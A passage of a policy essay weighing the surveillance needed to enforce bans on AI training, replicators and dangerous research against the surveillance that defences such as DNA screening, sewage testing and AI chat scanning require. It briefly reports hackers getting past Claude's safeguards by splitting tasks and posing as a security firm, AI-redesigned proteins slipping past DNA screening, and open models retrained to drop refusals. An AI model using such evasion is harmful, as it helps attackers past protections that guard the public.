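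Cameras, power sensors and inspectors would monitor the sites continuously. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Scher and colleagues want people on site because they expect developing secure on-chip monitoring to take another two to five years. They point out that two government inspectors already work permanently at each American nuclear power station, and that American slaughterhouses cannot operate without an inspector present.

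For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve in writing before training began. The developer would have to give officials supervised access to all the code and training data. The data could include medical or banking records, so this access could expose the private lives of people who have never trained a model. The draft therefore requires a log of who looked at the data and forbids inspectors to take any of it away.

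The draft also allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspected sites a year in each country. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. But the United States and China would both have to agree to each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory, which a country cannot do under the chemical weapons treaty. In practice, the two powers would rely on their own spies to check each other, and the draft calls for them to keep doing so.

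Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse several parts of the treaty, including the concentration of AI hardware and the tracking of researchers. They argue that building superintelligence would concentrate power far more than the treaty would, and they suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and shared control as safeguards. Each country would punish its own offenders, so an accused researcher would have whatever protection that country's courts provided.

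### What a cap does as training improves

The 16-chip limit is low enough to make a forbidden training run very slow. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second at a precision common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they reach 40 per cent of that speed. There are about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, so 16 chips can perform

16 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 2 × 10²³ operations a year

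At that rate, reaching 10²⁴ takes five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume the chips run at a lower precision, which doubles their maximum speed, and reach 50 per cent of that maximum. If four such groups could train one model together over the internet, they would need six to 15 months. The draft therefore bans research into training methods that would let people build superintelligence outside monitored sites.

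These times apply only to today's methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continues, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today, a scale the largest companies had reached by 2025, will take only 10²⁴ after

log(100) ÷ log(3) ≈ 4.2 years

A developer could then build an equally capable model without exceeding the cap. To keep such a model out of reach, governments would have to reduce both the cap on operations and the number of unmonitored chips by two-thirds every year.

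The price of using a finished model has also been falling, but that is a different trend. A company can charge less for its chatbot by running it on better chips without making it any easier for someone else to train one.

How soon monitoring would reach private homes depends on how fast training improves. The best gaming cards of 2025 are about a fifth as fast as an H100.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Years until a 10²⁶ run needs only 10²⁴ | Years until the 16-H100 limit must fall to one H100 | Years until it must fall to one gaming card |
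|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1.5 times | 11 | 7 | 11 |
| 1.1 times | 48 | 29 | 46 |

If the historical rate continued, a treaty that began by inspecting data centres would have to extend to video gamers' computers within about four years. Scher and colleagues accept this reasoning. They write that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them, and that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable".

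Progress would probably slow under a treaty, but it can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress. A jump like that would leave governments little time to lower their limits.

### Policing research

Scher and colleagues therefore want to slow the improvement. Their draft treaty restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the work that the treaty's technical body prohibited. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would still be allowed.

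This brings back Joy's problem of policing knowledge. The problem is narrower here because the draft lists the forbidden work and sets up a body to answer questions about doubtful cases. But a better way to train a medical model may also be a better way to train a general one, so officials would often have to read the work and judge what else it could do. As a precedent, the draft cites the American rule that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it is created, but acknowledges that the rule's constitutionality is unsettled. Ideas about algorithms would be harder to contain than bomb designs because far more people have the background to think of them.

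How many people officials would have to watch depends on how broadly they define the group. Scher and colleagues estimate that a few hundred researchers are critical to the most advanced AI, and that the leading companies employ about 5,000. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

The draft suggests interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. If two officials interviewed each researcher for a day twice a year, and each official worked 220 days a year, about 90 officials could cover 5,000 people, and about 1,300 could cover everyone who attends the conferences. Covering 20 million people would take more than 360,000 officials and would amount to mass surveillance. At the lower end, the system would resemble the vetting of weapons scientists, which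 is unpleasant for the scientists but leaves other people alone.

Scher and colleagues also recommend methods that require less surveillance. Funders could stop paying for forbidden research, and journals could stop publishing it. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, which gives them reason to comply. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre did for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. Medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods, so a laboratory that discovered a better method would risk exposure by using it at that scale.

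It could still test the idea on fewer chips. Many earlier advances took less computing power than eight H100s provide, which is half of what the draft would let anyone own without monitoring. The draft acknowledges that a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. A government would have only tips and ordinary intelligence work to use against such a group, and Joy had no better answer to the lone individual.

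AI systems that do research make monitoring harder. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously able to advance the creation of superintelligence much by themselves, so monitoring could concentrate on training. They warned that controlling how people use finished models would take more invasive measures. In the summer of 2026, according to Lifland and colleagues, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to pace automated AI development. One option Lifland and colleagues propose would limit the use of recent models for AI research, and another would require auditors to recognise when a company's models were doing such research.

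Enforcing a ban on AI research inside a company would mean monitoring employees at work. If models that anyone can rent become good enough to improve AI, a person or program would also have to read customers' conversations to find out whether they are using the models for forbidden research. Detecting a large training run doesn't require reading what people write, because an inspector can count operations instead.

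## The surveillance that defensive technology needs

The last premise of the surveillance charge relies largely on the claim by Postrel, More and Kurzweil that defensive technology could counter the danger while restricting liberty less than a ban would. But most defences have to detect an attack before they can stop it, so a fair comparison has to include the surveillance that defenders would carry out.

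Some defences involve monitoring the environment, for example by testing air or sewage. Others involve monitoring transactions, such as DNA orders, or monitoring people, by reading what they write or tracking what they do. A few, such as better ventilation, require no monitoring.

### Shields and police

Drexler made the surveillance objection in *Engines Of Creation* (1986), 14 years before Joy's critics did. He thought that only "universal policing on a totalitarian scale" could prevent independent work on nanotechnology forever, and that such policing by anything like a modern government would be about as dangerous as the technology.

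Drexler instead proposed *active shields*, microscopic machines that would patrol the environment as white blood cells patrol the body, destroying dangerous replicators. Engineers would first pit attacking and defending machines against each other in sealed, thumb-sized laboratories that would burn their contents if anyone tried to open them. Later they would test the best shields in space.

He argued that shields were possible because organisms have held off viruses and bacteria for a billion years, and because defenders have prepared positions and stockpiles. But his plan also depended on politics. He expected whoever first built assemblers to gain an overwhelming military lead and probably use it to stop rivals from catching up. Like a police force, the shields would then face only what attackers could gather in secret inside the protected territory.

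Drexler wanted the institutions that ran the shields to be subject to checks and balances and open to public scrutiny. He pointed out that democracies already control armies able to blast continents. That is some reassurance, but those armies do not normally patrol their own citizens' private property. He later worried about this himself, predicting that technology would make terrorism easy to suppress and that the great struggle would be "to keep this power from suppressing too much more" (quoted in Lewis, 2009).

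Joy thought shields would come too late, and he also feared that a shield might develop the equivalent of an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere it was meant to protect. His worry is about false alarms, which do more harm when the system kills whatever it flags than when it sends an inspector.

Kurzweil's alternative to a broad ban also included surveillance. In his October 2000 reply to Joy, he called for fine-grained relinquishment along with regulators, technological "immune" responses and "computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement organizations". He expected conflict with privacy and gave the example of the dispute over an encryption "trap door", which would let the authorities read otherwise secure messages, but he didn't say how he would settle it.

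Three years before Kurzweil told Congress that giving up nanotechnology would require a totalitarian system, he proposed automated police surveillance as part of his alternative to giving it up. The two positions are consistent, because police in a free country can use computers to follow suspects. But he never compared how much surveillance the two policies would need.

His model of a successful defence, antivirus software, raises fewer worries because it examines files on a computer whose owner has usually chosen to install it and can remove it. A police system that reads messages in transit doesn't give the people it protects that choice.

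### Three and a half hours to respond

Within weeks of Joy's essay, Freitas (2000) published the most detailed early study of defence against replicators, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. He calculated how fast self-copying machines could consume the biosphere and whether anyone would notice in time, and concluded that vigilant monitoring would give early warning in every case he examined.

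Most of these machines can be detected by their heat. At the energy use Freitas considered likely, machines that warmed the Earth by only about 4°C would take around 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster ones would run hotter, so infrared satellites would detect them sooner. On the seabed, instruments of the time could have detected the heat before the machines had used a billionth of the carbon there.

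His "gray dust" leaves much less time. These airborne machines would run on sunlight and build copies of themselves from the gases in the air. Starting from one machine, the dust would block 1 per cent of sunlight after 1.85 days, enough for instruments to detect, and all of it after 2.0 days. Defenders would have about three and a half hours to act.

That figure follows from the rate of growth:

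time to respond = *τ* × ln(1/*f*)

Here *τ* is the time a machine takes to copy itself, 2,750 seconds, and *f* is the fraction of full opacity at which someone notices. If *f* is 0.01, the defenders have 3.5 hours. Freitas thought better dust monitors might detect the machines at less than a hundred-millionth of full opacity, which would give the defenders about 14 hours. Instruments a million times as sensitive would thus add only 10.5 hours.

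The calculation ignores how long the dust takes to spread. Freitas estimated that winds of 10 metres a second would take about 30 days to carry it around the world from a single release. By his formula, covering the Earth in two days would require more than 200 evenly spaced release sites. An attack on that scale needs either an organisation or a lot of travel, so informants and ordinary detective work might expose it beforehand.

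Once the air was completely opaque, the machines would shade one another and stop multiplying exponentially, and they would still need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air. Freitas proposed storing 88 kilograms of defensive robots at each of a million sites, roughly one per town. Once airborne, they would spread a fine net that could sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day. These robots could not copy themselves, which removes one of Joy's worries about shields.

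The monitoring described so far covers air, sea and land. Freitas extends it to people when he considers a deliberate attack, in which machines multiply quietly until there are enough of them to start killing. Stopping them while they are still multiplying would require "extensive surveillance by the defensive authorities", and he gives two examples of the scale. About 100 billion microscopic monitors in each person's body, together filling a tenth of a cubic centimetre, would inspect every cell once a day. Inspecting every cell of the world's animals, plants and fungi once a year would take 10²¹ monitors.

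This surveillance is more intimate than Bostrom's freedom tag, which records what its wearer does. A machine that enters every cell could also, in principle, read a person's genes, detect drugs or reveal a pregnancy. Engineers could design it to report only foreign machines, but the public would have to trust that they had. Freitas did not say who would control the monitors.

His numbers also support Joy's fear of autoimmune disease. A human body contains about 10¹⁴ cells, including its bacteria. If a monitor wrongly identified an intruder once in every trillion inspections, each person would have about 100 false alarms a day. Across all animals, plants and fungi, there would be about 300 trillion false alarms a year. The monitors would need time for further checks before they destroyed anything.

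Freitas ended with three recommendations:

- an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves, with exemptions for biological work and computer simulations
- continuous infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface by satellite
- long-term research on countermeasures, with sampling of land, sea and air for replicators as the technology advanced

The first is a form of fine-grained relinquishment. Freitas wanted it because defenders need time and because simulations could continue without the danger. He did not explain how anyone would enforce it.

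In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) also wanted a legal ban on replicators that were not safe by design, backed by national and international penalties. They expected environmental monitoring to help defend against people and states that broke the ban. Under the Foresight guidelines, which they endorsed, developers should also build in audit trails and make every replicating system traceable. These records would track machines, but a register of who made or bought each one would also reveal something about its users.

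### A shield that might have to see into homes

Two decades after Joy's essay, some advocates of active shields conceded most of the third premise. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of an online book, says that looking for hostile biotechnology and nanotechnology would take an "unprecedented level of surveillance". Looking for dangerous molecules means watching small laboratories and general-purpose machines, unlike monitoring for nuclear weapons. Because people could make serious weapons in a small building, the institute doubts that homes can remain "privacy fortresses".

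Its answer is to limit what the watchers learn. A dog trained to smell explosives tells its handler whether a suitcase contains a bomb and nothing about the clothes. Similarly, sensors would encrypt everything they recorded, and software would reveal a recording only if it met conditions everyone had agreed on beforehand. Many independent parties would run the system and watch one another, and if one abused its power, the others would act together against it.

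The nearest precedent is discouraging. William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, built a prototype called ThinThread that would decrypt a person's data only if a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled it and chose a system without those protections.

The institute identifies a harder problem in its own design. The parties can see when one of them uses force illegitimately, but not when one secretly copies private information. The system must hide people's data while also proving that nobody is leaking it, which the institute calls a high bar.

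The institute also has "no simple answer" to the danger that one country might deploy a shield before the others, or attack because it fears that a rival will. It admits a "great fear" that a shield would itself amount to a permanent military takeover. Caplan feared something close to this from world government, and the proposal was meant to avoid it. The institute still wants people to try, because it expects surveillance and robotic enforcement to arrive anyway, without any internal controls.

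### Checking orders for DNA

Nobody has built an active shield, but biology already has a working defence that relies on monitoring transactions. Laboratories usually order the stretches of DNA they need from companies, which make them from sequences the customers send. That makes the companies a chokepoint, and many of them screen their orders.

Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, use software to compare each ordered sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and a specialist examines any match. They also check who the customer is and whether the customer has a legitimate use for the material. They keep the records for at least eight years. This screening mostly affects the privacy of scientists ordering through an employer.

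Screening can fail badly when its quality varies between suppliers or a buyer disguises an order. In 2023, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested it, with the FBI's approval, by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. They ordered in the name of an organisation that does no laboratory work, and 36 suppliers shipped the fragments. An attacker would still have needed the skill to assemble them into a live virus.

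Artificial intelligence has created another gap in screening. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that their DNA no longer resembled that of the originals. Existing screening software missed many of the new versions. After its suppliers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

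Companies worry about revealing their designs to whoever does the screening, as Joy expected. SecureDNA, a free system that Esvelt helped to develop, encrypts orders to address this. The software cuts an order into short overlapping pieces and scrambles each one with keys divided among several servers, so no single server can read the order. It compares the scrambled pieces with a list of hazards scrambled in the same way and reports only the matches. The scrambling also hides the list from anyone who might use it to choose what to order. A person still has to examine suspicious orders, and the supplier still knows who the customer is.

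The law has lagged behind. In 2024 the White House published a framework under which federally funded scientists would have to buy from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. Early in 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make screening compulsory for American suppliers. The European Commission proposed its own requirement in December 2025, as part of a biotechnology law. Britain has published voluntary guidance.

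A compulsory screening rule would enforce a ban as well as provide a defence. A supplier that refuses to sell smallpox DNA to an unauthorised buyer is doing what an inspector of fine-grained relinquishment would want. As with any chokepoint, people may find a way round it. Desktop machines can already make short strands of DNA, and if they become able to make whole genes, someone will have to put screening software inside them and stop owners from removing it.

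### Sewage, clean air and vaccines

If screening fails and someone releases a disease, the next task is to detect it. Since 2020 many countries have tested sewage for the virus that causes Covid-19. *Metagenomic* monitoring sequences all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a virus nobody was looking for. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also tests wastewater from aircraft and swabs from arriving passengers who volunteer.

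The formula for gray dust also applies to a plague. If infections double every three days, a system ten times as sensitive gives about ten more days of warning, and one a million times as sensitive gives about 60. Better monitoring therefore helps far more against a plague than against gray dust, whose population doubles in about half an hour.

A sewage sample from a treatment plant mixes the waste of thousands of people and normally identifies none of them. Samples taken further upstream come from fewer people and so give them less privacy. In August 2020 the University of Arizona found the coronavirus in the sewage of one student residence, tested all 311 people who lived or worked there and found two who were infected without symptoms. That was a sensible use of the data, but it also shows how a health agency can identify individuals by sampling a building's sewage and then testing its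 occupants. An agency could use the same method to look for illegal drugs.

Sequencing everything in a sample also picks up human DNA. In 2023 Liam Whitmore, David Duffy and colleagues reported recovering human DNA from water, sand and air while studying wildlife, sometimes in enough detail to show a person's sex and ancestry. Laboratories can filter out and delete human sequences. A law could require this, and inspectors could check the laboratories without learning anything about the public.

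Some of the best defences against a plague collect no data. Ventilation and filters remove viruses from indoor air. *Far-UVC* lamps kill germs with ultraviolet light of a wavelength that barely penetrates human skin or eyes. In a 2022 experiment, Ewan Eadie and colleagues continuously released bacteria into a room-sized chamber, and five such lamps reduced the number in the air by more than 98 per cent. The effect on infections in real buildings will probably be smaller, because conditions there are less controlled. The lamps also produce some ozone.

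Even a modest reduction in transmission compounds with each round of infection. Suppose each infected person infects three others. One case then leads to about 59,000 new infections in the tenth round. If cleaner air halves transmission, each person infects 1.5 others, and the tenth round has about 58. The epidemic still grows, but health officials have far more time to find it and make a vaccine, and much less reason to record who has met whom, as Singapore did.

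These measures also work regardless of who made the virus or whether its release was deliberate. They support the fifth premise better than anything the critics of 2000 described. But the equipment has to be in place before an attack, and clean indoor air does little against a disease that spreads through food, insects or crops. It would not help against a mirror bacterium growing in soil.

### Reading conversations with AI

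The leading AI companies now run defences that involve watching people. When someone asks a chatbot for help with a crime, the request goes to a company's computers, where software can examine it.

OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5, from August 2025, describes how the company screens conversations about biology. A fast program first checks whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a slower and more capable model checks whether the answer would help someone make a weapon, and can block it. The company may then review the account, ban the user and, in extreme cases, notify the police. Anthropic introduced similar filters for its most capable models in May 2025. Its published policy allows it to keep rule-breaking conversations for up to two years and the software's scores for up to seven.

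This monitoring has caught serious misuse. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. That November it described a hacking campaign against about 30 targets by what it said was a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had got round Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to work for a security firm. In both cases the company noticed only after some of the break-ins had succeeded, a delay that is tolerable for theft but would be too long to prevent a plague.

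The companies also check identities, because experts who protect computers need the same help as criminals who attack them. In February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, through which people who verify their identity can get more help with security work. This spares legitimate experts many refusals, but it links their names to questions that may be sensitive.

Deciding when to call the police is harder. OpenAI said in August 2025 that human reviewers examined conversations in which users appeared to be planning to hurt others, and that it might report an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. In June 2025 it had banned an account for content about violence but had not told the Canadian police, because it judged that the case did not meet that standard. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. After the *Wall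 Street Journal* reported that employees had debated contacting the police, OpenAI promised to change how it referred such cases.

A lower threshold might have helped, though nobody knows what the police would have done. It would also expose many harmless people. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. If software wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of them each week, reviewers would read the conversations of 80,000 innocent people. Some would be novelists, and others would be confiding thoughts they would never act on. These conversations can be more private than anything a chip registry would collect. OpenAI estimated that same month that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

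People also find new uses for records, as they did with TraceTogether. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and others ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September. In November the court ordered the company to give the newspapers' lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Courts and newspapers supervised this openly, unlike in a police state, but users who had deleted their conversations did not expect them to be kept.

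None of this monitoring covers *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the files that make them work. Anyone with suitable hardware can run one at home, where no company sees the conversation, and can retrain it to remove its refusals. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If that holds, scanning conversations delays access to a dangerous ability by about that long.

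To make scanning work for longer, governments would have to stop companies from publishing the most dangerous models, which is a form of relinquishment. Otherwise, they would have to monitor what people run on their own computers, as Andreessen and Howard said a ban would require. AI companies therefore can't offer user monitoring as a substitute for restrictions, because monitoring works only if some restriction keeps people from going elsewhere.

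Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed material about biological threats from a model's training data. This caused little loss of other abilities, and the model remained poor at the subject even after 10,000 steps of retraining on relevant texts. Filtering protects against misuse without requiring anyone to watch users. It fails if someone supplies the missing information in the conversation, and it probably works less well for hacking, because attack and defence require many of the same skills.

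### Defence without a central watcher

Vitalik Buterin made the best case that defence can work without central control in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by Andreessen. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a network that runs a cryptocurrency and other programs on computers owned by many independent people.

Buterin agrees with Andreessen that delaying most technologies does great harm, but he thinks AI is fundamentally different and deserves unusual care. He argues for *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people, especially those that spread power widely, ahead of technologies that help people attack or dominate others. His examples include pandemic response, resilient infrastructure and encryption. According to BeInCrypto's *Vitalik Cautions Over AI Totalitarian Future, Offers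 Alternative Approach*, he also warned against totalitarian surveillance technology, which a careless defender might build.

Unchained quotes his complaint that both sides of the AI debate have too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". Having a leading military power run the shields would be such a plan. A good air filter protects whoever installs it, whether or not people agree on who the villains are. If defences are cheap and widespread, no authority has to decide whom to watch.

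Buterin also thinks that defence makes government freer. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, summarised in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, he contrasts trading islands, which are hard to invade and tend to value freedom, with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. He also cites mountainous Switzerland. The pattern has large exceptions, because easy defence also protects oppressive governments from their neighbours. Japan is an island country, but for more than two centuries its rulers barred most foreigners and forbade their own people to leave.

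The argument is strong for disease and fairly strong for computer security, where engineers can fix a vulnerability before anyone exploits it. It is weaker for a superintelligence, because nobody knows what would defend against one. Buterin accepts this, and *Vitalik's new article* (Buterin, 2025), a translation of his essay "d/acc: one year later", offers two policies for AI. The first is to make users, deployers and developers legally liable for harm. If that proves too weak, he would support a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical time.

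His design for the pause tries to avoid both surveillance and favouritism. Every industrial AI chip would contain a lock that needed fresh digital signatures each week from three international bodies. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so they could not be used to switch off a dissident's computers and leave a government's running. The bodies would also not need to know what any chip was doing. Consumer devices would be exempt.

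Ordinary inspections would still have to check that factories installed the locks and that owners did not remove them, and chips made earlier would have no locks. Requiring all three signatures creates a greater risk, because any one body could stop the world's AI by refusing to sign. If each had a 2 per cent chance a year of refusing for a bad reason, the chance of an unjustified shutdown would be about 6 per cent a year. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce that risk but make a justified pause harder to start.

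So a leading opponent of central control accepts a limit on computing power as a last resort, and the limit he chose would reveal less about people than AI companies' existing monitoring for misuse.

### Bans and defences compared

| Measure | What it watches | Whose data it collects | Who holds the data | If one violator slips through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on large AI training runs | Chips and data centres | Large operators and some researchers | Inspectors and governments | A dangerous model may exist, and others may copy it |
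| Ban on creating mirror bacteria | A few laboratories, funders and suppliers | Specialists | Funders and regulators | The organism may spread with no defence ready |
| Ban on dangerous work that anyone can do at home | Homes, purchases and messages | Everyone | Police | Possibly catastrophe |
| DNA screening | Orders for DNA | Laboratories | Suppliers | The buyer still has to make the pathogen |
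| Sewage monitoring | Pooled waste | Neighbourhoods | Health agencies | Officials learn of the outbreak after it starts |
| Scanning AI conversations | What users write | Hundreds of millions of people | AI companies, and sometimes courts and police | The attacker gets help, and the company may notice later |
| Freitas's cell monitors | Every cell | Everyone | He did not specify | Other monitors may catch the machines while they multiply |
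| Ventilation, far-UVC and vaccines | Nothing, apart from health records for vaccines | Almost nobody | Clinics | Fewer people fall ill |

The critics' fifth premise is most convincing for airborne diseases, whether natural or engineered, because measures that don't monitor anyone could provide much of the protection. For nanotechnology, active shields would require monitoring more places than a ban on replicators would, as long as few laboratories can build replicators. For AI, limiting large training runs would for now expose much less of private life than scanning conversations does, but that advantage disappears if training becomes cheap enough to do at home.

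A government can also combine a ban with defensive technology. Suppose a ban stops 90 per cent of attacks and a defence stops 90 per cent of the rest. If their failures are unrelated, only one attack in a hundred succeeds. A ban alone would have to stop 99 per cent of attacks to do as well. By the earlier calculation for a million sites, raising the chance of catching a violator within two years from 90 to 99 per cent takes 216,000 more inspections a year. Good ventilation might make those extra inspections unnecessary.
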